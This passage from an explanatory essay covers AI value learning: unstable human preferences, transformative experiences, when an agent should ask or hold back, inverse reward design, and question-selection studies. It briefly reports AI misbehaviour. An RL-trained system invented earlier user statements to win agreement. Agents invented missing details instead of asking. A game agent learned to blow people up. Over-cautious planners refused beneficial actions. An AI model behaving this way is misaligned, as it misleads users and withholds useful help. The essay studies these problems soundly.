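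In one pair, the first patient stood to gain 20 years of life and would be able to work afterwards, while the second stood to gain 10 years and would not. Participants gave their own usual answer 99.6% of the time. In another pair, the patient who stood to gain more years was obese, had spent less time on the waiting list and had no elderly dependants. Participants split almost evenly between the two patients, and each gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. Across the other pairs, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in the clear cases and 86–88% of the time in the controversial ones.

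Few participants can have considered these particular patients before, yet on the clear cases nearly all of them had an answer and kept it. Even on the controversial cases, most people seem to have had a preference with some noise in it. But the researchers picked the clear pairs because they expected agreement, and the pairs were new combinations of familiar features. The study also didn't vary the method of asking, whereas Slovic's examples compared choosing with naming a price or filling in a number.

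AI developers who train chatbots on people's ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), seldom check for such instability. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they should do so before deciding how to combine the ratings. They distinguish genuine preferences, preferences that raters form on the spot, and "non-attitudes", where raters have no preference but answer because the task demands it. A rater who gives wildly different scores to the same routine greeting probably has no preference about it, but one who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that an AI can reasonably learn.

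A non-attitude is included in S as a value although no value exists, so an AI that generalizes from it is generalizing from noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but this doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, because consistent people may hold different views from inconsistent ones.

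Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same question again later, rewording it, and checking whether the answers fit the person's related attitudes and actual choices. If Ben's answers pass these tests, he probably has a value to predict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also has a language model prompt people to think about trade-offs before they settle on an answer, on the grounds that people in new situations turn vague values into definite preferences by reflecting. Reflection can make answers more stable, but the model's prompts then become part of the reason people hold them.

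When people construct their preferences as they are asked, many outcomes can have more than one value, depending on how the question is put. This happens mostly when the options are close or hard to compare. The two casino bets, for example, had exactly the same average payoff. Few people would prefer losing 24 chips for certain to winning 12, however they were asked, and Ariely and colleagues grant that some experiences are plainly good or bad.

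### Outcomes that change the person

Suppose Ben has no children and doesn't want any. He would rate becoming a father at −20, because he values his sleep and his free weekends. If he had a child, he would love the child more than anything he now cares about, and would rate fatherhood at 70. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative, because Ben can't know beforehand what it is like to love his own child, and having one would change what he wants.

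An AI can help with Ben's ignorance by learning from other parents and from what it knows of Ben, and it may predict the 70 quite accurately. It still has to decide whether 70 or −20 is the value of his becoming a father. De Font-Reaulx's definition seems to favour 70, since that is how Ben would judge fatherhood on encountering it. But taken literally, the definition would also give a high value to an outcome in which an AI lets Ben lose his job and gives him a drug that makes him delighted to be unemployed, because the drug would change how he judges unemployment.

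Going only by Ben's present values would rule out the drug, but it would also count against parenthood, education and other experiences that people are often glad changed them. A compromise is to ask what Ben now thinks about the way he would change. He may be willing to let a child change his priorities but not a drug, even if both would leave him equally satisfied. The AI can try to predict this present opinion, which the outcome can't alter. This won't settle every case, since Ben may have no opinion about a kind of change that nobody has gone through.

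Subtler influence poses the same difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when people form preferences partly by interacting with an AI, the AI helps produce the evidence it learns from. If developers measure success only by how well an AI satisfies the preferences people express, they can't distinguish an AI that serves people from one that teaches them to want what it can easily supply. The paper also points out that people's preferences differ across time horizons, so an AI fitted to their preferences at one moment may put a passing wish ahead of a long-term commitment.

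Whole societies change as well. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor who designed a mechanical computer, had built an AI and told it to protect women. In middle-class England at the time, women couldn't vote and were expected to run the household, so an AI that learned the concept of a woman from that society might have protected women by keeping them at home. Technology could cause similar changes. If Armstrong's teddies had stayed legal, people who grew up with them might see banning them as cruel, and might be right.

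An AI might try to forecast what people will come to value, but there is little evidence on whether this works. Kim and Lee's reconstruction of past support for same-sex marriage worked backwards from answers people gave after attitudes had started to change. Someone in 1992 would have had to predict that change without those answers. Even if a forecast were accurate, it would be unclear whether the AI should act on it. If an AI treats people according to the values it expects them to have in 2060, it may help bring those values about, which would make the forecast seem correct.

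Some apparent changes in values are easier to predict because only the means to what people value have changed. People in 1850 didn't mind going months without electricity, but people now would because their hospitals, heating and work depend on it. An AI that knew how much someone in 1850 cared about staying warm and alive could have predicted, from a description of a modern city, that they would dread a blackout there. It could do this from the person's lasting values and an account of what the new technology does, without forecasting any moral change.

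When a person's intrinsic values change, there is more than one target to predict, because the person would answer differently before and after the change, and both answers have some claim to count. If the experience is entirely new, the target may also be unknown. Many disasters raise neither difficulty. For example, Ben would hate to lose his father to the plastic-eating microbe, and although grief might change him a good deal, it is unlikely to make him glad of the loss.

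### Values that rest on a mistake

In de Font-Reaulx's example, a smoker wants to smoke because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the smoker rates the pleasure at 15 and serious lung disease at −400, and that smoking raises the risk of disease by ten percentage points. The formula for inferring an outcome's value from its consequences gives smoking a value of 15 if the AI uses the smoker's beliefs, and 15 − 40 = −25 if it uses the facts.

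De Font-Reaulx refers readers to the philosopher Peter Railton on whether an AI should help this person smoke. Railton proposed judging what is good for someone by what a fully informed version of them would want for them as they actually are. The words "as they actually are" matter because a fully informed smoker has no use for a leaflet about lung disease, but would want the actual smoker to read one.

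The smoker's informed value is settled, even if it is unknown, because an AI that knows the medical facts can calculate it. The AI can use the result without overriding anyone by telling the smoker about the risk and seeing what they decide. The calculation is less certain when the facts are numerous or upsetting. Ghafouri and colleagues mention the well-known finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate, although the information is the same. A perfectly informed person would know both descriptions but might still be swayed by whichever came to mind first, so there may be several fully informed versions of Ben who disagree.

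Arguments can undermine values, just as facts can. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection gave people values that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. They compare learning this to discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The trees might still be native there, but you would no longer have a good reason to think so.

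Some of the arguments challenge particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species, while others challenge all moral values. Dale and Saad say that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that those that challenge all moral values are arguably the least plausible. If one of those succeeded, and there were no way to get from our present values to better ones, developers couldn't even make a reasonable guess about which values are correct.

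Ben would still have his values, because V is a psychological fact about him, and he would go on hating blackouts whatever role evolution played in that. The arguments matter if developers want the AI to follow the values he would have after learning and thinking more. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose this person would give up the belief after learning all the facts, including how it evolved, and reflecting on them. Their actual and reflective values then differ. To predict the reflective value, the AI has to know how the person would respond to a philosophical argument that philosophers haven't settled.

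Someone could also want their AI to take such arguments into account, or to defer to experts who do. Even an AI that follows people's ordinary preferences may then have to assess the arguments, and it might change its own values in response, in ways nobody intended. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant ideas from the AI's training data, because too much of what a useful AI has to know involves those ideas.

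No one knows how an unfinished argument will end, and it has more than one possible outcome if the values people end up with depend on which arguments they hear first. The most sweeping version, if right, would mean that people can't find the correct values, but not that there are none. Even if people's values changed a lot, they would still reject much of what they reject now. For example, Dale and Saad describe an argument that undercuts self-interest but not concern for everyone's welfare. It might persuade Ben that his own father matters no more than anybody else's. He would then have even more reason to fear the microbe, because it would threaten everyone else's father too.

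## Asking or holding back when a prediction is unreliable

An AI doesn't have to predict every value correctly if it can identify which of its predictions are unreliable. Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers in Ben's attic. It estimates a 90% chance that he would be glad to be rid of the box, which would be worth 10 to him, and a 10% chance that the papers matter to him, in which case losing them would be worth -200. Interrupting him with a question would be worth -1.

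| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the box out | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −11 |
| Leaves it alone | | 0 |
| Asks, and throws it out only if he says yes | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |

Acting on the robot's best guess is the worst of the three options, even though the guess is probably right. Asking is better than acting when the chance of a mistake times the resulting loss is greater than the loss from asking. In this example, that is true for any chance above 0.5%. If the papers were worth only 5 to Ben, the chance would have to be above 20%.

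An AI's uncertainty alone isn't enough to determine whether it should ask or hold back. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an AI shouldn't hand over a decision just because it is very uncertain, since the person may do no better. It also describes systems that ask a question only when they expect the information to be worth the interruption.

The calculation also depends on the 10% being about right. If the robot put the risk at 0.1%, throwing the box out would seem worth 9.8 and asking only 9.0, so it wouldn't ask. An AI that picks its highest-rated option is especially prone to this mistake because that option is often one it has overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

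### Noticing a new case that matters

Nearly every situation is new in some way, so a robot that stopped for each one would be useless. A robot needs to detect when the novelty could affect how a person values the outcome.

One method is to keep several versions of V′ that all fit S and check whether their predictions differ. The pairs of weights that fitted the dinner ratings of Nora, the vegetarian, give similar predictions for a lentil soup from a new recipe but different ones for the cultivated burger. So the system should ask her about the burger and can go ahead with the soup.

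This fails if all the versions leave out the same thing, because they will then agree on a wrong answer. It can also flag far too many predictions as unreliable. If Nora has never eaten from a square plate, her ratings give as little evidence about square plates as they do about meat without killing. A system that considers every possible weight would have to ask about both. To ignore the plate, it needs some prior knowledge of what people tend to care about.

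### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of reasoning to goals that a designer writes down. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay on dirt paths where it can. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, and it works in the places she has in mind. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the function as written may drive into it.

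Inverse reward design treats Alice's function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that designers usually write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated goal produces in the test environment)

A higher β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true goal, given the one Alice wrote.

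Suppose each type of terrain has a weight, and the true value of a route is the sum of the weights of its squares. Alice's test environment has no lava, so the lava weight never affects a route's value there. Her choice is equally consistent with every lava weight, and the robot is left with the range of weights it started with. In the same situation, a recommender that penalizes large weights would set the lava weight to 0, because only the penalty would affect it.

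The robot still has to decide what to do with this range. Let it earn 20 for reaching the target and lose 1 for each square of dirt. The long path crosses ten squares of dirt, while the short one crosses four of dirt and two of lava. With three equally likely lava weights, all invented, the paths are worth:

| True weight of a lava square | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 10 |
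| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 | 10 |
| Average | 16 | 10 |
| Worst case | −4 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes average reward drives through the lava, because averaging discards what it has inferred about its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, so it takes the longer route around the lava.

In the simulations, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the stated goal literally. It avoided lava even when it had no lava sensor and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot had to make a harder inference, because the sorting meant that Alice's goal was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

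The method also helped when two features stopped matching. Two sensors agreed on every square in the test environment, but in the new environment one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The cautious robot headed for targets that both sensors detected.

The weakness is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. The table would be the same if the new squares were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be key to fixing this.

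A cautious planner also needs a baseline for comparing options, because its worst case depends on where the scale's zero point is set. An uncertain robot that compares each route with staying put tends not to move. Comparing each route with typical behaviour in the designer's test environment worked best in these simulations, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right baseline to vary from one situation to another.

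*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applied similar caution to a robot that learned its goal from a different kind of evidence, human demonstrations. In a three-dimensional simulation, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios and took less risk than related methods in all three. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the 2017 method and also favours actions whose reward varies little across the possible true goals.

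### Choosing what to ask

If an AI can ask only a few questions, it should choose ones whose answers help it predict many other things. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CAPE that does this to learn how new users like things explained. For instance, a physical therapist who asks how to treat back pain wants anatomical detail, while a patient who asks the same question wants plain instructions.

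CAPE first learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For each new user, it picks the question that should reveal the most about what sort of user this is, asks it, and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate from the answer. After five rounds of this, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the profile to a language model that writes the response.

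Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users are casual and half formal. Humour is wanted by 90% of casual users and 10% of formal ones, while half of each group wants short answers. Before asking anything, CAPE puts the chance that a user wants humour at 50%, and the chance that they want short answers at 50% too. But only the question about humour helps distinguish the two groups. If the user says no to humour, the chance that they are formal rises from 50% to 90%. If 80% of formal users and 10% of casual ones want precise definitions, the chance that this user wants them rises from 45% to 73%, although the question didn't mention definitions.

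Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. They scored each final answer by how well it fitted the user's preferences. A model with no information about users scores 0, and one with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask useful questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
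| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| No questions, average user's preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning system mostly asked everyone the same questions. In one example, it asked a casual user and a formal user the same five questions. It found one of the casual user's three preferences and none of the formal user's. CAPE changed its questions after the first answer and found all three preferences for both users.

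The average user is a more useful baseline than reinforcement learning. Assuming that everyone has average preferences scored 75.5 without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Most of that gain came from knowing how preferences correlate. Choosing the most informative questions instead of random ones saved about one question per user.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users, who may answer more consistently than real people. CAPE makes efficient use of other people's ratings, but it can only ask about preferences from a fixed list that those people have already rated. It could ask Nora whether she likes humour, but not whether she objects to killing animals, unless someone had put that on the list.

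Asking users about their preferences doesn't always help current models. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, instructing them to find out how simulated users liked things explained before answering. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the final answers suited users less well than answers the model gave without trying to personalize them.

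The models could ask up to five questions but averaged only about 1.5, and those that asked more generally did better. But when Li and colleagues made the models ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved their answers to social problems and worsened those in mathematics and science. Even giving a model the user's full profile lowered the share of problems it solved correctly from 65.2% to 61.8%. So the models seem to do worse partly because it is difficult to use preferences while solving a problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle both better.

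### Armstrong's three stages

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) proposes a research programme to build systems that handle new situations themselves and ask for help when they can't. Its three stages follow his account of how people handle new situations: they recognize that a situation is new in a way that affects values, select the relevant concepts, then reach a decision and use criticism to improve it.

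He expects each stage to be useful before the next one is finished. An AI that has mastered only the first can stop before it does damage. With the second, it can also ask a question that gives the person a clear picture of the problem. For instance, Nora's assistant could ask "Would you like this burger?", but it would learn more for later choices by asking "Do you avoid meat because of the animals or because you dislike it?" With the third, it should need to ask fewer questions.

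The evidence so far comes mainly from games. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which an agent runs through an obstacle course to get a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave the agents no further rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
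|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.4% |
| Asks a person which goal is correct | 71.7% |

The standard agent did little better than one that simply ran right, and it sometimes jumped against the end wall forever with the coin visible behind it. The researchers' algorithm identified both possible goals from unlabelled images of the new levels. Pursuing both added about six percentage points, and asking a person to choose between two pictures added about six more.

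A single well-chosen question can evidently help a lot, but this result comes from one game with only two plausible goals. The agent that asked also practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps before its final test, which may explain some of its lead. The company Aligned AI owns the algorithm and hasn't made it public, so others can't easily test how widely it works.

In a second game, Armstrong tried to have an agent detect its own mistake. The player rescues people by drilling through obstacles so that they can walk off the screen, and a yellow score bar grows with every rescue. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear. From recordings of good play, the agent learned to value the growing yellow bar more than the rescue. The agent valued the yellow face too, so it learned to blow everyone up.

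The agent then compared the moments its learned goal rated most highly in its own play with those in the recordings. A classifier could tell them apart immediately but took longer to tell early levels from later ones, which suggested that the difference came from a faulty goal and not just from new scenery. The agent wrote a second goal that counted the suspicious moments as bad, and saved nearly everyone by choosing actions that scored well even on whichever goal rated them lower. Adding the two goals together with equal weight was much less reliable.

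Armstrong acknowledges that the check can't distinguish a harmful trick from a brilliant new strategy, because both look unlike the recordings. He calls the game only an illustration. His algorithm has also learned to tell tanks from dark skies in a reconstruction of the parable about tanks in the woods, but he notes that an ordinary image classifier could probably do this with enough data.

These results are encouraging for the first stage, but none of them shows whether an AI can select the right concepts for something like the semi-sentient teddy bears, where most of the difficulty is in listing the possible goals. Armstrong says it is a judgement call whether the three stages belong together, and that the way to find out is to try. He also expects the work to make AIs more capable in general, so he wants researchers to do it early, while models are weaker and easier to control.

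### Learning only what a task needs

Another way to reduce bad predictions is to give the AI fewer values to predict. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two versions of value learning. An ambitious learner tries to find out what someone wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after their death. A narrow learner finds out what they are trying to do now, such as schedule an appointment, and helps with that.

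A narrow learner doesn't have to decide how many people there should be in a thousand years or whether an uploaded mind can be happy. Christiano argues that it could still accomplish a lot, because people have clear intermediate goals such as keeping control of their AIs, gaining resources and better understanding what they want. An AI could pursue these ingeniously while people took their time with the harder questions. But he says it isn't clear that this is enough, because a clever machine will eventually make plans that no human would think of.

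Intermediate goals can also stop being useful. In a discussion of the essay, one reader asked what an AI that knows people want US dollars would do if the dollar collapsed. Without knowing what the money was for, it might sell everything its owner has for worthless notes. Another participant replied that such an AI could have a rough idea of people's final goals, such as not dying, without trying to maximize them. This seems right, but the AI would again need to work out one value from another, since it has to know that dollars matter because of what they buy.

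A narrow task can also have wide effects. An AI asked only to clear plastic from the sea could use a microbe that also eats the insulation off power cables. To reject that plan, it has to know how people feel about electricity and the hospitals that depend on it, which are unrelated to the sea. Narrow learning therefore reduces the number of values an AI needs to learn only if something also limits what the AI can affect, such as a rule that it may use only nets and boats.

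### When people can't give a reliable answer

The calculation about the attic assumes that Ben always gives the right answer. If he instead wrongly says yes to 40% of the boxes he would regret losing, the value of asking falls from 8 to 0, no better than leaving everything in the attic. If he approves every request without looking, it falls to −12, worse than if the robot had never asked.

Too many questions can produce this carelessness. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about 1% of them, someone has to answer 100 questions a day. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent can't work out its place in the queue on its own. An agent that has other work to do may also do better to ask early. On 864 artificial cases, a method that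 took this into account cut average costs by 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

Language models are not yet good at judging when to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews tests in which models tended to ask too few questions and agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), no leading model asked at the best time for any kind of missing information. Some never asked, while others asked too much, in as many as 52% of sessions. An agent may ask too early, about something it would soon have found out, or too late, after doing something it can't undo.

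In theory, an AI can ask for help less and less often and still be safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can make irreversible mistakes. It asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and relies on what it has learned in familiar ones. They prove that, over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

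The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learns in one state applies well to similar ones. For values, this assumes that much of the problem is already solved, because the cultivated burger resembles beef in almost every respect except the one that may matter to Nora. Learning may also be very slow. The guaranteed limit on the agent's total shortfall relative to its mentor grows with time T roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the average shortfall that this limit allows takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

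The agent also learns to do only about as well as its mentor, who may not know what to do about an outcome nobody has encountered. People construct many preferences when asked, so the answer an AI gets may not reflect a value the person already held. Bose and colleagues say that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't yet considered. An AI can explain what a new technology would do before asking Ben about it, but the explanation will influence his answer.

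An AI may even have a reason to influence Ben's answer. It writes the question, and if its V′ rates a plan highly, it expects to gain from a yes. Something like this happened when Bose and colleagues tried more talkative and cooperative simulated users. The system trained by reinforcement learning invented things the users had supposedly said earlier, and the users went along with it. One safeguard is to have a separate system write the question in several ways. If Ben's answers then differ, the AI should treat the matter as unsettled rather than pick the answer it prefers.

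### When doing nothing is costly

Holding back is only safe if nothing bad happens in the meantime. Suppose the papers in the attic are damp and spreading mould, so that leaving them there would have a value of −20 for Ben. Asking is still best, at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 6. But if nobody can reach him, throwing the box out (−11) is now better than leaving it (−20).

Plaut and colleagues give a starker example, which they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. Caution doesn't help because the agent has to take one of them. It needs a mentor or some prior knowledge.

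Medicine has cases almost as hard. The young woman in a persistent vegetative state can't answer questions, and continuing to feed her is as much a decision as stopping. A rule to change nothing when in doubt would keep her alive for years, whether or not she would have wanted that.

An AI often has a less drastic option. The robot could move the damp box to the garage, which stops the mould and lets Ben decide later. Keeping options open is sensible when an AI doesn't know what someone wants, but every choice closes off some options, so the AI has to judge which ones the person might need. Moving the box makes sense because Ben might want to keep the papers but wouldn't want to keep the mould.

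Caution does the most harm when the unfamiliar outcome is a very good one. A planner that avoids whatever is absent from its training data would refuse to release a cure for dementia for the same reason it would refuse to release the microbe. It can tell them apart if it can predict what each would do, and that people want to remember their children and want hospitals to have electricity. The planner may still be right to ask before releasing the cure, for example about side effects that people might mind, but it would have no reason to treat the two as equally dangerous.
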